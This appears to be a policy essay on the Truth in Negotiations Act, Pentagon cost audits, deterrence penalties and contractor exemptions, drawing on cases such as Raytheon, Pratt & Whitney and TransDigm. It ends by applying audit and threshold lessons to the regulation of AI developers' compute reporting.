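In fiscal year 2024, $9.3 billion of the disputed money came from forward pricing audits, in which DCAA mostly examines a contractor's estimates before the government agrees to a price. An auditor may dispute an estimate because the contractor left out a fact or because the forecast seems too high, so the total doesn't measure how much data was false. Contracting officers also ruled that year on $12.0 billion of disputed costs, mostly from earlier audits, and upheld the auditors' objections to $5.9 billion.

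DCAA's annual report combines TINA audits with audits of contractors' business systems and of compliance with the Cost Accounting Standards, the federal rules on how large contractors must measure costs and assign them to contracts. Auditors disputed about $3.5 billion in this combined category in 2024, but $3.3 billion of that was DCAA's estimate of the money at stake in the systems and accounting audits. The TINA audits therefore disputed at most roughly $250 million for defective pricing.

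DCAA issued 12 reports on defective pricing audits in fiscal year 2025, compared with an average of more than 2,200 completed audits a year between 1987 and 1991. In those 12 reports, DCAA questioned about $236 million. In the largest, it recommended a price cut of $74.1 million because a contractor had not submitted its most accurate, complete and current labor hours, the same kind of omission GAO had complained of in the 1950s.

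The 2025 total of $236 million is about a third of the 1991 figure, even before inflation, but DCAA did less than a hundredth as many audits, so the drop doesn't show that contractors became more honest. The average finding in 2025 was almost $20 million, which suggests that the agency now saves these audits for cases where it expects to find a lot.

Several changes help explain the drop. Congress has raised TINA's threshold, so the law covers fewer contracts. DCAA has also shrunk. GAO's *DCAA Contract Pricing* reports that DCAA's staff reached about 7,000 work years in the 1980s, and that it had 3,778 authorized personnel in fiscal year 2025. DCAA prioritizes audits that the law requires and those that contracting officers request, mainly forward pricing audits. It estimates that these saved $11.70 for every dollar they cost in 2024, and argues that audits do the most good before the government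 settles on a price.

That is a reasonable use of scarce auditors, but it leaves most certificates untested after the deal. DCAA recently set up a central unit to manage TINA audits and other work, so the number may rise again.

### Does certification lower prices?

The audit figures cannot measure the effect of the law requiring contractors to certify their cost data, because every contract in a defective pricing audit required that certification. If auditors find few defects, it could mean that certification makes contractors careful or that the auditors are missing defects. Estimating the law's effect would require a comparison with similar purchases made without a certificate.

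GAO wrote in 1993 that TINA had been "instrumental in providing data needed to negotiate contracts". This is a well-informed opinion, but it is more about the supply of data than the effect on prices.

DCAA offers some evidence that audits deter false claims, though not in price negotiations. When a contract reimburses a company for its actual costs, the company submits a yearly statement of those costs. In fiscal year 2024, contractors removed $4.2 billion from 1,229 of these statements, more than five times the amount auditors formally disputed in audits of such statements. DCAA presents the deletions as a sign of deterrence, but only the costs that companies removed before an auditor questioned them, because they expected an audit, are evidence of that. The total also includes costs that companies withdrew only after an auditor had questioned them, which shows that auditors catch errors.

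A better test would compare contractors' profits on contracts slightly above and slightly below TINA's dollar threshold, because these contracts may be much alike apart from the certificate. The comparison would fail if contractors or officials split purchases to stay under the threshold, because the two groups would then differ in other ways. An unusual cluster of contracts just below the threshold would be a warning sign of this.

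The increase from $2.5 million to $10 million in July 2026 creates another opportunity. Suppose that profits on the newly exempt sole-source contracts rise from 12 to 15 percent of cost, while profits on contracts just above $10 million rise from 12 to 13 percent. The second group shows what would probably have happened anyway, so the estimated effect of losing the certificate would be:

(15 − 12) − (13 − 12) = 2 percentage points

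Officers can still ask for uncertified data, so this would measure the effect of the certificate and the liability attached to it, rather than of all disclosure. The researcher would also need to know what the work actually cost. For fixed-price contracts without certified data, that information may exist only in the contractor's books.

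## How large must a penalty be before honest reporting pays?

A contractor that deliberately hides a supplier's lower quote keeps the extra money if nobody finds the quote and loses money if an auditor does. Hiding the quote pays on average unless the loss, multiplied by the chance of suffering it, exceeds the gain. In 1992 that chance was so small on many contracts that the loss would have had to be about 44 times the gain. TINA's basic remedy is repayment of the overcharge, which only equals the gain.

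### The deterrence condition

Suppose a contractor gains G from a false report, and auditors examine the contract with probability p. The contracting officer then upholds a share s of the money the auditors question. The Pentagon calls this share the sustention rate. For each dollar upheld, the contractor pays m dollars, including the dollar it gives back, so m is 1 if it only repays the money and 2 if it also pays an equal penalty.

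On average, the false report costs the contractor p × s × m × G. Honesty pays when that cost is greater than the gain:

p × s × m × G > G

Dividing both sides by G gives:

p × s × m > 1, or m > 1 / (p × s)

The size of the overcharge drops out, so the same multiple is enough for a small lie and a large one.

For p, take DCAA's plan to audit one in 15 high-risk contracts worth less than $10 million. For s, GAO's December 1992 report gives 34 percent, the share that officers upheld in the first half of fiscal year 1992. The multiple needed was therefore:

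1 / (1/15 × 0.34) = 44.1

If repayment were the only consequence, a contractor that hid $100,000 of savings on such a contract would lose about $2,270 on average. The penalty for knowingly submitting defective data would raise the average loss to about $4,530. Interest would add a little to both amounts.

Repayment alone cannot make honesty more profitable than overcharging, no matter how many audits there are. Even if DCAA examined every contract and contracting officers upheld every dollar it questioned, a dishonest contractor would only have to return the overcharge, which would leave it with as much money as an honest one.

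The estimate of 44 depends on several simplifications, and some of them matter a great deal:

| Assumption | Multiple needed |
|---|---|
| One in 15 contracts audited, 34 percent upheld | 44 |
| Officers uphold 40 percent, as in fiscal year 1992 as a whole | 38 |
| Officers uphold 57 percent, as in early fiscal year 1993 | 26 |
| DCAA audits one in 30, its plan for medium-high-risk contracts | 88 |
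| Auditors overlook half of the hidden data | 88 |
| Officers uphold every dollar that was truly hidden | 15 |
| DCAA audits every contract, 34 percent upheld | 3 |

The sixth row matters because auditors questioned some of the money by mistake. If officers mostly threw out bad findings, a contractor that really had hidden a quote faced worse odds than the 34 percent suggests. Auditors probably also checked larger contracts more often. But DCAA did not always complete its planned audits, so one in 15 may be too high.

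A contractor caught overcharging can lose more than the money it pays back. It also has legal bills and a damaged reputation, and the Pentagon can withhold payments or refuse it new work. If getting caught also cost the company future profits worth ten times the overcharge, m would rise from 1 to 11. But the threat to stop buying is weak when only one company can make a missile the Pentagon needs.

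The condition also describes only a contractor that would lie whenever lying was profitable. Many people would not, which is consistent with the finding that most audited contracts had no defective pricing. But a rule that relies on conscience still gives an advantage to the least honest companies.

### Why officers upheld so little

The sustention rate, the share of costs questioned by auditors that contracting officers upheld, fell from 49 percent in fiscal year 1988 to 40 percent in 1992. Over those five years, officers upheld $846 million of the $1.84 billion questioned in the cases they settled. In 1993, GAO checked a selection of these settlements against the original documents and found that their true rate was 29 percent, not the 40 percent the Pentagon had reported. GAO had not chosen the cases at random, so its correction may not apply to the rest.

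Even when officers upheld an amount, the government did not always recover all of it, because on an incentive contract it recovers only its own share. In one such case, the Pentagon recorded $5.2 million as upheld but cut the contract by $2.4 million.

Contracting officers were right to reject some findings. DCAA recommended a $5.3 million cut to a Navy contract for training equipment because the contractor had not disclosed prices it held before it signed its certificate on February 1, 1988. The contracting officer concluded that the contractor did not yet have those prices when the two sides agreed on the contract price three weeks earlier. In 1992 DCAA reviewed more than 1,000 of its outstanding reports and reduced the amounts questioned in 146 of them, by $169 million in total. Those reductions would raise the sustention rate even if officers became no stricter, because the rate is the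 share of the questioned amount that officers uphold.

In other cases the government had kept poor records. A contractor faced a $5.1 million claim for failing to disclose a supplier's updated proposal, and produced its negotiator's notebook to show that the two sides had discussed the new figures. The Navy had nothing to contradict it. In another dispute, neither side could prove whether the contractor had disclosed a quote, so they agreed to "split the difference".

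Officers also settled for less when they thought they were right. One decided that a contractor owed the full $1.3 million that DCAA had recommended, for failing to disclose its actual labor hours on similar contracts. The officer later accepted $875,000 to avoid years of litigation. Such a settlement can be sensible. If the government had a 60 percent chance of winning $1.3 million and faced legal costs of $200,000, going to court would be worth $580,000 on average, less than the settlement. But other contractors can see that the government accepts 67 cents on the dollar, and an officer settling one case has little reason to consider how the settlement affects them.

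Delay made low settlements more attractive. In September 1986, DCAA reported $37 million of defective pricing in an Army purchase of combat vehicles, and it later reduced the figure to $35 million. The contracting officer thought only about $11 million was recoverable, then cut the claim again by using a different baseline. After five meetings, the Army settled in December 1990 for slightly more than $5 million. Officials in the Pentagon inspector general's office told GAO that buying offices often gave these cases low priority because of the pressure of new business.

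### The penalty that officers did not use

Congress added the penalty for knowing submissions in November 1985, after witnesses complained that contractors had little reason to supply good data or settle quickly. By 1993 GAO had found no case in which a contracting officer had imposed it, and the Pentagon knew of none. Most of the cases GAO examined involved contracts older than the penalty, but the officers it interviewed said they would not consider using it.

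They regarded a knowing submission as fraud, and the Justice Department handles fraud cases. In a 1987 memorandum, the Pentagon's inspector general told officials to refer any violation that might warrant the penalty to investigators, and to suspend action on the contract while the Justice Department considered a criminal case. An officer who suspected that a contractor had lied would therefore lose control of the settlement. The purchasing regulation only repeated the statute and instructed officers to consult a lawyer.

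GAO argued that officers could use the penalty without proof of fraud, for example when a contractor had ignored its own procedures or left a known fault in its estimating system uncorrected for years. This stretches the word "knowing", because a company can know that its system is unreliable without knowing that a particular quote is missing. A smaller penalty for carelessness, which officers could impose without accusing anyone of lying, would have suited these cases better.

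Officers were also reluctant to charge interest, and failed to do so in seven of the ten cases where GAO found that the regulations required it. In one of the seven, DCAA recommended a $2.8 million cut plus interest, but the Navy settled for $1.2 million off a later contract, without interest. So m was close to 1 unless the Justice Department took up the case.

### Triple damages and whistleblowers

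The Justice Department's main civil tool is the False Claims Act, which dates from the Civil War, when Congress was angry about army suppliers' prices. Bodenheimer, McLaughlin and Crawford explain in *Defective Pricing & The False Claims Act* that the Act applies to anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for government money. The government can recover three times its loss, plus a fixed penalty for violations.

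"Knowingly" here covers not only actual knowledge but also deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard for the truth. It does not cover innocent mistakes or ordinary negligence. A company may therefore be liable if it tells its negotiators never to ask the purchasing department for recent quotes, but not if it mistypes a quote.

The government must also show that the falsehood was material, meaning it could influence a decision to pay. If the case rests on a violation of TINA, the government generally has to prove defective pricing first. Bodenheimer and colleagues call this something like a double burden. They write from the contractors' side, and Bodenheimer helped represent United Technologies in the case below, but the court decisions they cite support the point.

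The act can apply without a TINA certificate. In a case that began before TINA existed, Foster Wheeler told the Navy in 1958 that it had lost money on an earlier contract, but GAO's auditors found that it had made a 31 percent profit. The company had also changed the listed weights of boiler parts to make the materials look more expensive.

Triple damages make m equal to at least 3. With a sustention rate of 34 percent, that would satisfy the deterrence condition only if auditors examined about 98 percent of contracts. The act can also raise the chance of detection, because it lets private persons sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of what it recovers. Suppose ten employees know about a hidden quote, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one of them does so is:

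1 − 0.95^10 = 40 percent

That is six times the one-in-15 chance of an audit, although a large reward may also attract weak claims.

### Raytheon

In October 2024 Raytheon, which makes missiles and radar, agreed to pay $428 million for knowingly failing to provide truthful cost data on many contracts between 2009 and 2020, according to the Justice Department's *Raytheon Company to Pay Over $950M in Connection with Defective Pricing*. The settlement was the second-largest recovery for procurement fraud under the False Claims Act. Raytheon admitted that it had misrepresented labor and material costs, earned more profit than the Pentagon had agreed to, and billed the same costs twice on another contract.

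Raytheon separately admitted to criminal schemes involving two contracts, one for Patriot missile systems and one to operate a radar. Its employees had given the Pentagon false information during negotiations in 2012 and 2013, and in 2017 and 2018. The Pentagon overpaid by $111.2 million, which Raytheon agreed to repay along with a criminal penalty of $146.8 million. The Justice Department counted the repayment toward what Raytheon owed in the civil case, so the total for defective pricing and double billing was about $575 million. The rest of the $950 million concerned bribery in Qatar and breaches of export rules.

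For the two criminal schemes, repayment and the criminal penalty give a multiple of:

(111.2 + 146.8) / 111.2 = 2.3

A penalty of that size would deter a contractor only if the contractor expected at least a 43 percent chance of having to pay it. The true multiple may be higher because the civil settlement may include extra damages for the same contracts. The Justice Department did not break down the $428 million by contract. Raytheon also had to accept an independent monitor for three years, and the government could still consider barring it from new contracts.

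The settlement resolved a whistleblower suit filed by Karen Atesoglu, a former employee. Her share was $4.2 million, or about 1 percent of the civil recovery. Raytheon received a smaller criminal penalty because it cooperated, even though the Justice Department complained that the company had been unreasonably slow to produce documents before March 2022.

### The engine data that nobody read

The government did much worse against United Technologies, although the courts agreed that the company had made false statements. Its Pratt & Whitney division had long been the only supplier of engines for the Air Force's F-15 and F-16 fighters. In the early 1980s the Air Force brought in GE Aircraft as a rival, in what became known as the Great Engine War. According to the appeals court opinion in *United States v. United Technologies Corp* (Sutton, 2015), Pratt misstated its expected materials, inflation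 and supplier discounts in its 1983 offer because it hoped to discourage the Air Force from dividing the work.

The plan failed. GE won three-quarters of the engines in the first year, and every year after that the Air Force invited both companies to improve their offers. Pratt lowered its prices each time and won almost two-thirds of the work in the final year.

In 1998, the government asked the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals for a price reduction under TINA, a claim Bodenheimer and colleagues put at $299 million. The board agreed that some of Pratt's cost data were defective but refused to cut the price. For the first year, it found that no DCAA auditor, price analyst, contracting officer or member of the Air Force's cost panel had reviewed the data before the award. For the later years, it found that the Air Force had judged the prices by comparing the two companies' offers.

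These findings defeated the usual presumption that the government relied on a contractor's data. The government argued on appeal that it should get back a dollar for every dollar overstated, even without showing that it had relied on the data. A federal appeals court rejected that argument in 2006 (*Wynne v. United Techs. Corp*, FindLaw).

A parallel case under the False Claims Act lasted ten years longer. The trial court first imposed about $7 million in penalties and found that the Air Force had lost nothing, but an appeals court told it to reconsider the damages. In its 2013 announcement, *United Technologies Corporation Liable for Over $473 Million for Inflating Prices*, the Justice Department called the new result a record for a case tried under the act. With restitution and interest, the award came to $657 million on top of the penalties.

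Sutton's opinion overturned the damages award. The government's expert had assumed that each dollar of falsely reported cost raised the price by a dollar, and had refused to consider how competition affected the price. If the Air Force had paid no more than a fair market price, it had suffered no damages that could be tripled.

In June 2016, 33 years after the false offer, the trial court entered its final judgment. Midpage's *United States v. United Technologies* (2016) lists $7.09 million in penalties, $1.18 million in profits that Pratt had to give up, and interest. Bartlit Beck, the law firm that defended the company, puts the total at $11.1 million.

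An agency that collects certified reports should therefore assign someone to read them and record how they affected its decisions. Otherwise it may be unable to show later that a false report did any harm. The $7.09 million penalty stood because the False Claims Act penalizes the false claim itself, whatever the government lost. This kind of penalty would suit an AI regulator, which has no overpayment to triple. But $7.09 million was tiny for engine contracts worth billions, and a fixed penalty deters a large company only if it is large relative to the company's possible gain.

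### Which reports to audit

In 1968, the economist Gary Becker made the bet behind the deterrence condition central to the study of law enforcement. In *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, a reprint of the 1968 article), he assumes that people commit an offense when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and resources. The government can respond by raising either the chance of conviction or the punishment. Raising the chance of conviction requires spending on police and courts, while raising a fine costs very little. The cheapest policy would therefore be to audit rarely and impose enormous fines.

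This policy is limited by what a company can pay. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, show that fines deter too little when the right fine exceeds the offender's wealth. If a contractor hid $200,000 of savings on an $8 million contract, a multiple of 44 would produce a bill of $8.8 million, more than the whole contract was worth. Becker also mentions that people with judicial experience commonly believe the probability of punishment affects offenders more than its severity does.

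If the law caps the penalty, the government has to audit more or uphold more of what it finds. Rearranging the condition gives the lowest audit rate that works, p > 1 / (s × m):

| Total paid per upheld dollar | 34 percent upheld | 57 percent upheld | 90 percent upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | Impossible | 88 percent | 56 percent |
| $3 | 98 percent | 58 percent | 37 percent |
| $10 | 29 percent | 18 percent | 11 percent |
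| $44 | 7 percent | 4 percent | 3 percent |

Better evidence can therefore replace many audits. With triple damages, raising the sustention rate from 34 to 90 percent would cut the number of audits needed by more than 60 percent.

Auditors can also choose which reports to examine. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets With Costly State Verification*, studied situations where only the owner knows what they have unless someone pays to check. The model helps explain why so many loans are simple debt. A lender owed a fixed repayment doesn't need to know how much the borrower earned. It only needs to inspect the books when the borrower claims to be unable to pay, because that is the report a dishonest borrower would make.

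Baron and Besanko (1984), in *Regulation, Asymmetric Information, and Auditing*, applied similar reasoning to a company whose prices a regulator sets. The company knows its costs better than the regulator does and gains by exaggerating them. In their model, the best policy is to audit when the company reports high costs, and to order a refund if the actual costs are lower than the report implied. A report of low costs leads to a lower price, so the regulator has little reason to check it.

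A regulator of AI developers could do the same with compute. Suppose developers report 40 large training runs, 30 above a legal threshold and ten slightly below it, and the regulator can carry out five audits. If it chooses at random from all 40, a developer that understates its compute faces a one-in-eight chance of an audit. Even if every audit detects the understatement, the penalty must be more than eight times the gain to deter it. If the regulator audits only runs below the threshold, the chance rises to one in two, and the penalty need only be more than twice the gain.

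Outside information can further narrow down which reports to audit. Menichini and Simmons analyze a model in which the auditor can buy an imperfect signal of the truth, and find that the auditor should target particular combinations of signal and report. An obvious target would be a low compute figure from a data center that used a lot of electricity.

This approach works only if companies believe the audits will happen. Pollrich (2017), in *Mediated audits*, describes a problem that Baron and Besanko had already noticed. Once the threat of an audit makes a company's report informative, the auditor no longer gains from paying to check it. An agency that judges itself by the money it recovers will be tempted to stop auditing honest companies, which gives them less reason to stay honest. Outsiders also find it hard to tell whether an agency is following a random audit plan. A law could help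 by requiring the agency to carry out a minimum number of audits each year and publish how many it completed.

### The danger of punishing honest mistakes

Very large penalties may deter the companies a government most wants to work with. Suppose a small company earns $700,000 on an $8 million contract and accidentally overstates its costs by $50,000. With a penalty of 44 times the overstatement, it would owe $2.2 million if the error were found, about three times its profit. Most errors would go unnoticed, so the average cost of the rule might be modest, but a small company may refuse a contract that carries even a slight risk of ruin, leaving the work to the large firms that already dominate it. Auditors' mistakes add to the risk. In 29 of the 67 settlements GAO reviewed, the contracting officer dismissed or reduced the finding because the audit was wrong or inconclusive.

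This is a serious objection to applying a large multiple to every error, though GAO's audits did not measure how many companies stayed away from defense work. The objection is weaker against a large multiple for deliberate lies, as long as investigators can tell lies from honest mistakes. They will sometimes get this wrong, and a larger penalty will then do more harm to an innocent company.

A small penalty also discourages a company from admitting a mistake. Suppose a company discovers, after signing a contract, that it accidentally overcharged the government by $100,000. If it reports the error, it repays $100,000. If it keeps quiet and would only have to repay the money if caught, its expected loss is about $2,270 at the 1992 odds.

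Confessing an error costs less than hiding it when p × s × m is greater than 1, provided that only companies that hide errors pay the multiple m and those that report them repay just the original amount. If both groups pay the multiple, silence is always cheaper, because a company that confesses is certain to pay, while one that hides the error pays only if the government catches it and upholds the claim. The government should also act quickly on confessions. GAO describes a contractor whose own auditors found an undisclosed cost report. The contractor told the Air Force in February 1988 and recommended a price cut of $3.2 million, but the Air Force did not adjust the contract until July 1991.

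AI developers could avoid some liability by learning less about their models. A contractor needs cost records to run its business, but a developer can often choose whether to run another safety test. If it faced a heavy penalty for every honest reporting error, it might run fewer tests or stop publishing results that the law didn't require. A regulator could reduce that temptation by requiring a minimum set of tests and letting developers correct honest errors without a fine.

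## How do sellers stay outside the disclosure rules?

Penalties for false certificates can deter only companies that must sign them, and many sellers never do. TINA does not cover contracts below a dollar threshold, commercial products, or certain agreements outside ordinary procurement law. In December 2025 Congress quadrupled the threshold and added an exemption for companies that do little traditional defense work.

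### TransDigm and the dollar threshold

TransDigm makes aircraft parts, and it is the only supplier of most of what it sells. It grows by buying other companies that make such parts, and it sets prices by what customers will pay, not by what a part costs to make. At the request of Congress, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Business Model for TransDigm Group Inc* (2021) examined its Pentagon contracts from January 2017 to June 2019:

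| Contract value | Contracts | Total |
|---|---|---|
| More than $750,000 | 90 | $300.4 million |
| $600,000 to $750,000 | 39 | $26.8 million |
| $250,000 to $600,000 | 162 | $68.4 million |
| Less than $250,000 | 4,822 | $173.0 million |

TINA's threshold was $750,000 until July 2018 and $2 million after that, so more than 95 percent of the contracts fell below it. The contracts under $750,000 accounted for only 47 percent of the money.

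The auditors examined 153 of the small contracts more closely, covering 107 parts. Contracting officers had asked TransDigm for uncertified cost data on 26 of the parts. No rule required the company to provide it, and it did so for only two. TransDigm later gave the auditors cost data for 152 of the contracts. They set a reasonable profit at 15 percent of cost and concluded that the company had earned more than that on 150 of the contracts, by a total of at least $20.8 million. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Pentagon seeks refunds as pressure piles on spare parts maker TransDigm*, the Pentagon had paid $38.3 million in total. If the other $17.5 million was cost plus 15 percent, the parts cost about $15 million to make, and the Pentagon paid roughly two and a half times that.

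The officers had approved all 153 prices as fair and reasonable. In 104 cases they relied on what the Pentagon had paid before, which works only if the earlier price was fair. In January 2018, for example, an officer accepted the price of a hose coupling because it matched the price from May 2017. The auditors found an excess profit of about 1,700 percent on that contract.

TransDigm replied that the auditors had ignored real costs and that the Pentagon paid less than commercial buyers for similar parts. It also objected that they measured profit against cost instead of revenue. Measuring against cost raises the percentages but does not change the dollar amounts. Smithberger (2022), in *Price Gouging in Military Contracts*, testimony for the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, answered that the disputed costs included taxes, which federal rules exclude from this kind of analysis.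 The 15 percent standard is more open to challenge because it comes from a limit on research contracts that reimburse a company's costs. A company that accepts a fixed price takes more risk and might deserve more profit. But even with a 50 percent profit, the Pentagon would have paid about $23 million, some $15 million less than it did.

It is less clear that TransDigm kept its contracts small on purpose. Toh and Gledhill (2025), in *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe*, write that it "arranged" for them to fall below the threshold. The inspector general instead points to the Pentagon's habit of ordering a few parts at a time, and 72 percent of the contracts were for less than $50,000. If the company had been deliberately keeping its contracts below the threshold, they should have clustered just under $750,000. The $150,000 band below that amount held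 39 contracts, or 26 per $100,000, compared with 46 per $100,000 in the next band down. These counts show no cluster, although bands this wide could hide a small one, and the threshold changed partway through the period.

Smithberger told Congress that nobody had broken any law. TransDigm had not signed a certificate for these contracts, so the Pentagon had no claim for defective pricing and could only ask for a voluntary refund. The company had refunded $16.1 million after an earlier audit, under pressure from Congress.

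### Commercial products

TINA exempts commercial products on the theory that a market has already tested their price. But the legal definition is much broader, and includes products "of a type" that the public buys and products that a company has merely offered for sale. A part that only one company makes and only the military buys can therefore count as commercial.

GAO's *Spare Parts Contracts* (2021) reports that the Defense Logistics Agency, which buys most of the Pentagon's spare parts, awarded 136 contracts above the disclosure threshold without competition between fiscal years 2015 and 2019. The agency exempted 77 of them (57 percent) as commercial, obtained certified data for 57, and waived the requirement for the other two. It granted one of the waivers, for a $1.9 million vehicle parts contract, because officials expected the threshold to rise to $2 million before they signed the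 contract.

Officers can ask for uncertified data on a commercial product, but getting any kind of cost data can take a long time. GAO studied ten sole-source contracts and found no outright refusals to provide data, but late data had helped delay seven of the contracts. In one case the Air Force wanted invoices to prove that a company's other customers were commercial buyers. The company offered copies with the buyers' names blacked out. After more than 120 days of discussion, it let officials read the originals at its office, and the Air Force then negotiated a price about 5 percent lower.

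The largest saving came on a $157.7 million contract for helicopter engine parts. The data took more than ten months to arrive, and the final price was about 25 percent, or roughly $53 million, below the company's first proposal. The real saving may be smaller, because the company may have started high expecting to bargain. On a contract for bomb racks, the delay made the need so urgent that the Air Force paid about 5 percent more than the company had proposed, to avoid grounding aircraft.

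Smithberger thought the delays were probably deliberate. Some delays in GAO's cases had innocent reasons. The helicopter engine, for example, had been out of production for about 30 years, and the contractor had to find companies that could still make the parts. GAO chose the ten contracts partly for how long they took, so seven in ten is not an estimate of how often delays occur.

### Agreements outside procurement law

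The Pentagon can also buy through "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from TINA and the usual competition rules. Congress created them in the 1990s to make it easier for the military's research arm to work with private companies, and later let the whole department use them. If a prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can move to production without taking other bids. Toh and Gledhill cite GAO figures showing that awards grew from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has since made these agreements one of the default ways to buy software, according to Defense Daily.

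Flexible agreements make sense for research, where nobody knows in advance what will work or what it will cost. But they can also let a buyer commit too early. In 2018 the Army signed such an agreement with Microsoft, worth up to $22 billion, for augmented-reality headsets. Four years later, auditors found the Army still had not defined how well the headsets had to work for soldiers to accept them.

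### What Congress changed

The defense policy law signed on December 18, 2025, raised several thresholds (Crowell & Moring, *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2025). Two of them concern the Cost Accounting Standards (CAS) for large contractors.

| Rule | Old threshold | New threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Certified cost data under TINA | $2.5 million | $10 million |
| Any CAS coverage of a contract | $2.5 million | $35 million |
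| Full CAS coverage | $50 million | $100 million |

Inside Government Contracts points out that a change to a contract signed before July 2026 can still require a certificate at $2.5 million.

The law also exempts "nontraditional" defense contractors from certifying cost data to the Pentagon, whatever the size of the deal. Haynes Boone's *Warfighting Procurement Authorization* (2025) calls this the greatest change in the law. A company qualifies if it has had no contract with full CAS coverage for at least a year, so even a large, old company can qualify. The exemption also frees these companies from the Pentagon's rules on estimating systems. Those systems were a main source of the overpricing GAO found around 1990. Officials can waive the exemption but must notify Congress, and Crowell & Moring expects waivers to be rare.

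The higher CAS threshold extends this exemption to more companies. A company that won a $60 million contract under the old rules could come under full CAS coverage and lose its nontraditional status. It would now keep that status, so it wouldn't have to certify its costs on later Pentagon contracts either.

The board that writes the accounting standards has also been cutting them back. In July 2026 it rescinded two standards and most of two others (Smith 2026, *CAS Board Finalizes Rule Aligning 4 Cost Accounting Standards With GAAP*). In a September memo, Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary, told the Pentagon to move contractors to the ordinary accounting principles that companies use to report to investors, and to rely first on the audits contractors already undergo (Edwards 2026, *Pentagon Memo Seeks to Eliminate Industrial Base Barriers*). Ordinary accounting can show whether a whole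 company made money, but it gives much less guidance on how to divide overhead between a missile contract and the company's other work. David Berteau told Federal News Network that there would be "a long journey" between the memo and actual contracts.

### The August 2026 memo

Four weeks earlier, Feinberg had asked contractors for more information about their costs. *Supplier Cost and Pricing Transparency* (2026), an August 18 memo from the Department of War (the Pentagon's new name), calls for "full transparency" from every contractor and subcontractor on deals of $10 million or more, "regardless of whether cost and pricing data requires certification". Only off-the-shelf products are exempt. The memo also says the Pentagon will explore software links that pull cost data directly from companies' financial systems.

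Feinberg's two memos complement each other. The Pentagon would stop telling companies how to keep their books and would ask to see the books they already keep. This could solve a problem that certificates never solved, which is that a contractor can leave a supplier's $900 quote out of its submission. The quote would be harder to hide if the Pentagon could read the contractor's purchasing system.

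However, access alone does not replace a certificate. A company that certifies its data must point out the quote, but with only a software link, the government would have to search for it among millions of entries. A memo also cannot give the government the price reduction that TINA provides. The $10 million minimum would exclude nearly all of TransDigm's contracts.

In its memo, the Pentagon doesn't explain how the system would work or who would pay for it (Jamison, 2026, *Pentagon Memo Seeks Access to Contractor Financial Systems*). The Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group, warned that the approach could slow purchases and discourage companies from taking defense work. John Ferrari, a retired Army general, thought the system might only standardize how companies report their costs, without giving the Pentagon unrestricted access to their records. The Pentagon also has trouble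 collecting the reports it already requires, and admits in the memo that thousands of contractors' cost reports are overdue.

### Lost entrants or lost money

Supporters of the exemptions argue that the old rules cost the Pentagon more in lost competition than they saved. A company that sells mostly to private customers may have no system for tracking costs the government's way, and it may not build one for a single contract. Haynes Boone says the 2025 law reduces burden, risk and barriers to entry for everyone except a core group of large contractors. According to Executive Gov, the Senate Armed Services Committee worried that the accounting standards favor incumbents. The Pentagon's November 2025 *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* promised to remove anything that slows down contracts, "especially the Truth in Negotiations Act".

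Toh and Gledhill reply that contractors track most of these costs anyway and can charge the government for the work of complying. They blame some of the delay on companies that are slow to hand over data. They count more than 20 inspector general reports of overcharging since 1998, and they would lower the threshold to $750,000. In a 2015 analysis that Smithberger cites, the Pentagon judged a higher threshold "unlikely to provide cost savings".

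The argument about new entrants is weaker than it sounds, because TINA already exempts contracts where rival bids set the price. A start-up that wins a contract against an established contractor has nothing to certify. The new exemption therefore matters mostly when the newcomer is the only bidder, which is when the Pentagon most needs to see its costs. The best reply is that a company might avoid the first, competitive contract because it expects to become the sole supplier later and doesn't want to disclose its costs then. That is plausible, and it could justify a temporary exemption, perhaps for a company's first few years of defense work, but not one that can last as long as the company stays below the CAS thresholds.

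### The Pentagon's AI agreements

In 2025 the Pentagon awarded four technology companies contracts worth up to $800 million in total to develop military uses of their general-purpose AI models. The contracts average up to $200 million each, about 20 times the new TINA threshold. Toh and Gledhill expect many AI purchases to exceed the threshold but think other exemptions will cover them.

Which exemption applies depends on how the Pentagon buys. A license for a model that the developer also sells to the public would normally count as commercial. TINA does not apply to a military prototype built under an other transaction agreement. Since December 2025, an AI developer without a fully CAS-covered contract can also claim the exemption for nontraditional contractors. Most developers whose customers are mainly private probably qualify.

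The commercial label can also cover systems that no private customer could buy. The Army's licenses for Palantir's Maven Smart System, which helps commanders analyze satellite images and drone footage, count as commercial. Palantir sells companies similar software for managing supply chains, but Toh and Gledhill doubt that anyone could sell the public a system adapted to classified data. Without cost data, an officer would usually compare prices, but only a few companies sell the most advanced models. Some purchases involve no competition. *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work* (Wakeman, 2026) describes an order for agencies to find uses for the company's software, with no mention of the justification that the law requires for skipping competition.

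The August memo could cover some of these deals. A standard chatbot subscription would probably be exempt as an off-the-shelf product, while a model adapted for military use might not be.

Even under full TINA coverage, a developer would have to disclose only facts that bear on the price. It could accurately certify every salary and chip rental without disclosing a failed safety test. To see test results, the Pentagon has to ask for them in the contract. Toh and Gledhill recommend that it negotiate access to the data it needs for meaningful testing.

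### Dollar thresholds and compute thresholds

A compute threshold such as 10^26 FLOP triggers a developer's legal duties much as TINA's $10 million threshold triggers a contractor's. Both thresholds are easy to apply because an official needs only one number and doesn't have to judge how risky a contract or a model is. Most small companies can also tell at once that these duties don't apply to them.

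But the Pentagon knows the price of its own contract, so a contractor cannot understate it to escape TINA. Only the developer knows how much compute it used for training. The duties triggered by a compute threshold therefore depend on the developer's own report, and a developer that understates the figure avoids all the later checks too.

Both thresholds also give companies a reason to stay just below them, which they can do without lying. A buyer and seller could split a $24 million order into three orders of $8 million and avoid the certificate. A developer planning a run of 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP could train on about 6 percent less text, stay below 10^26, and still get a model that is almost as capable. TransDigm's case shows that a seller can benefit without planning to, because the buyer's ordering habits kept the contracts small. An AI developer has more control because it chooses the size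 of its own training runs.

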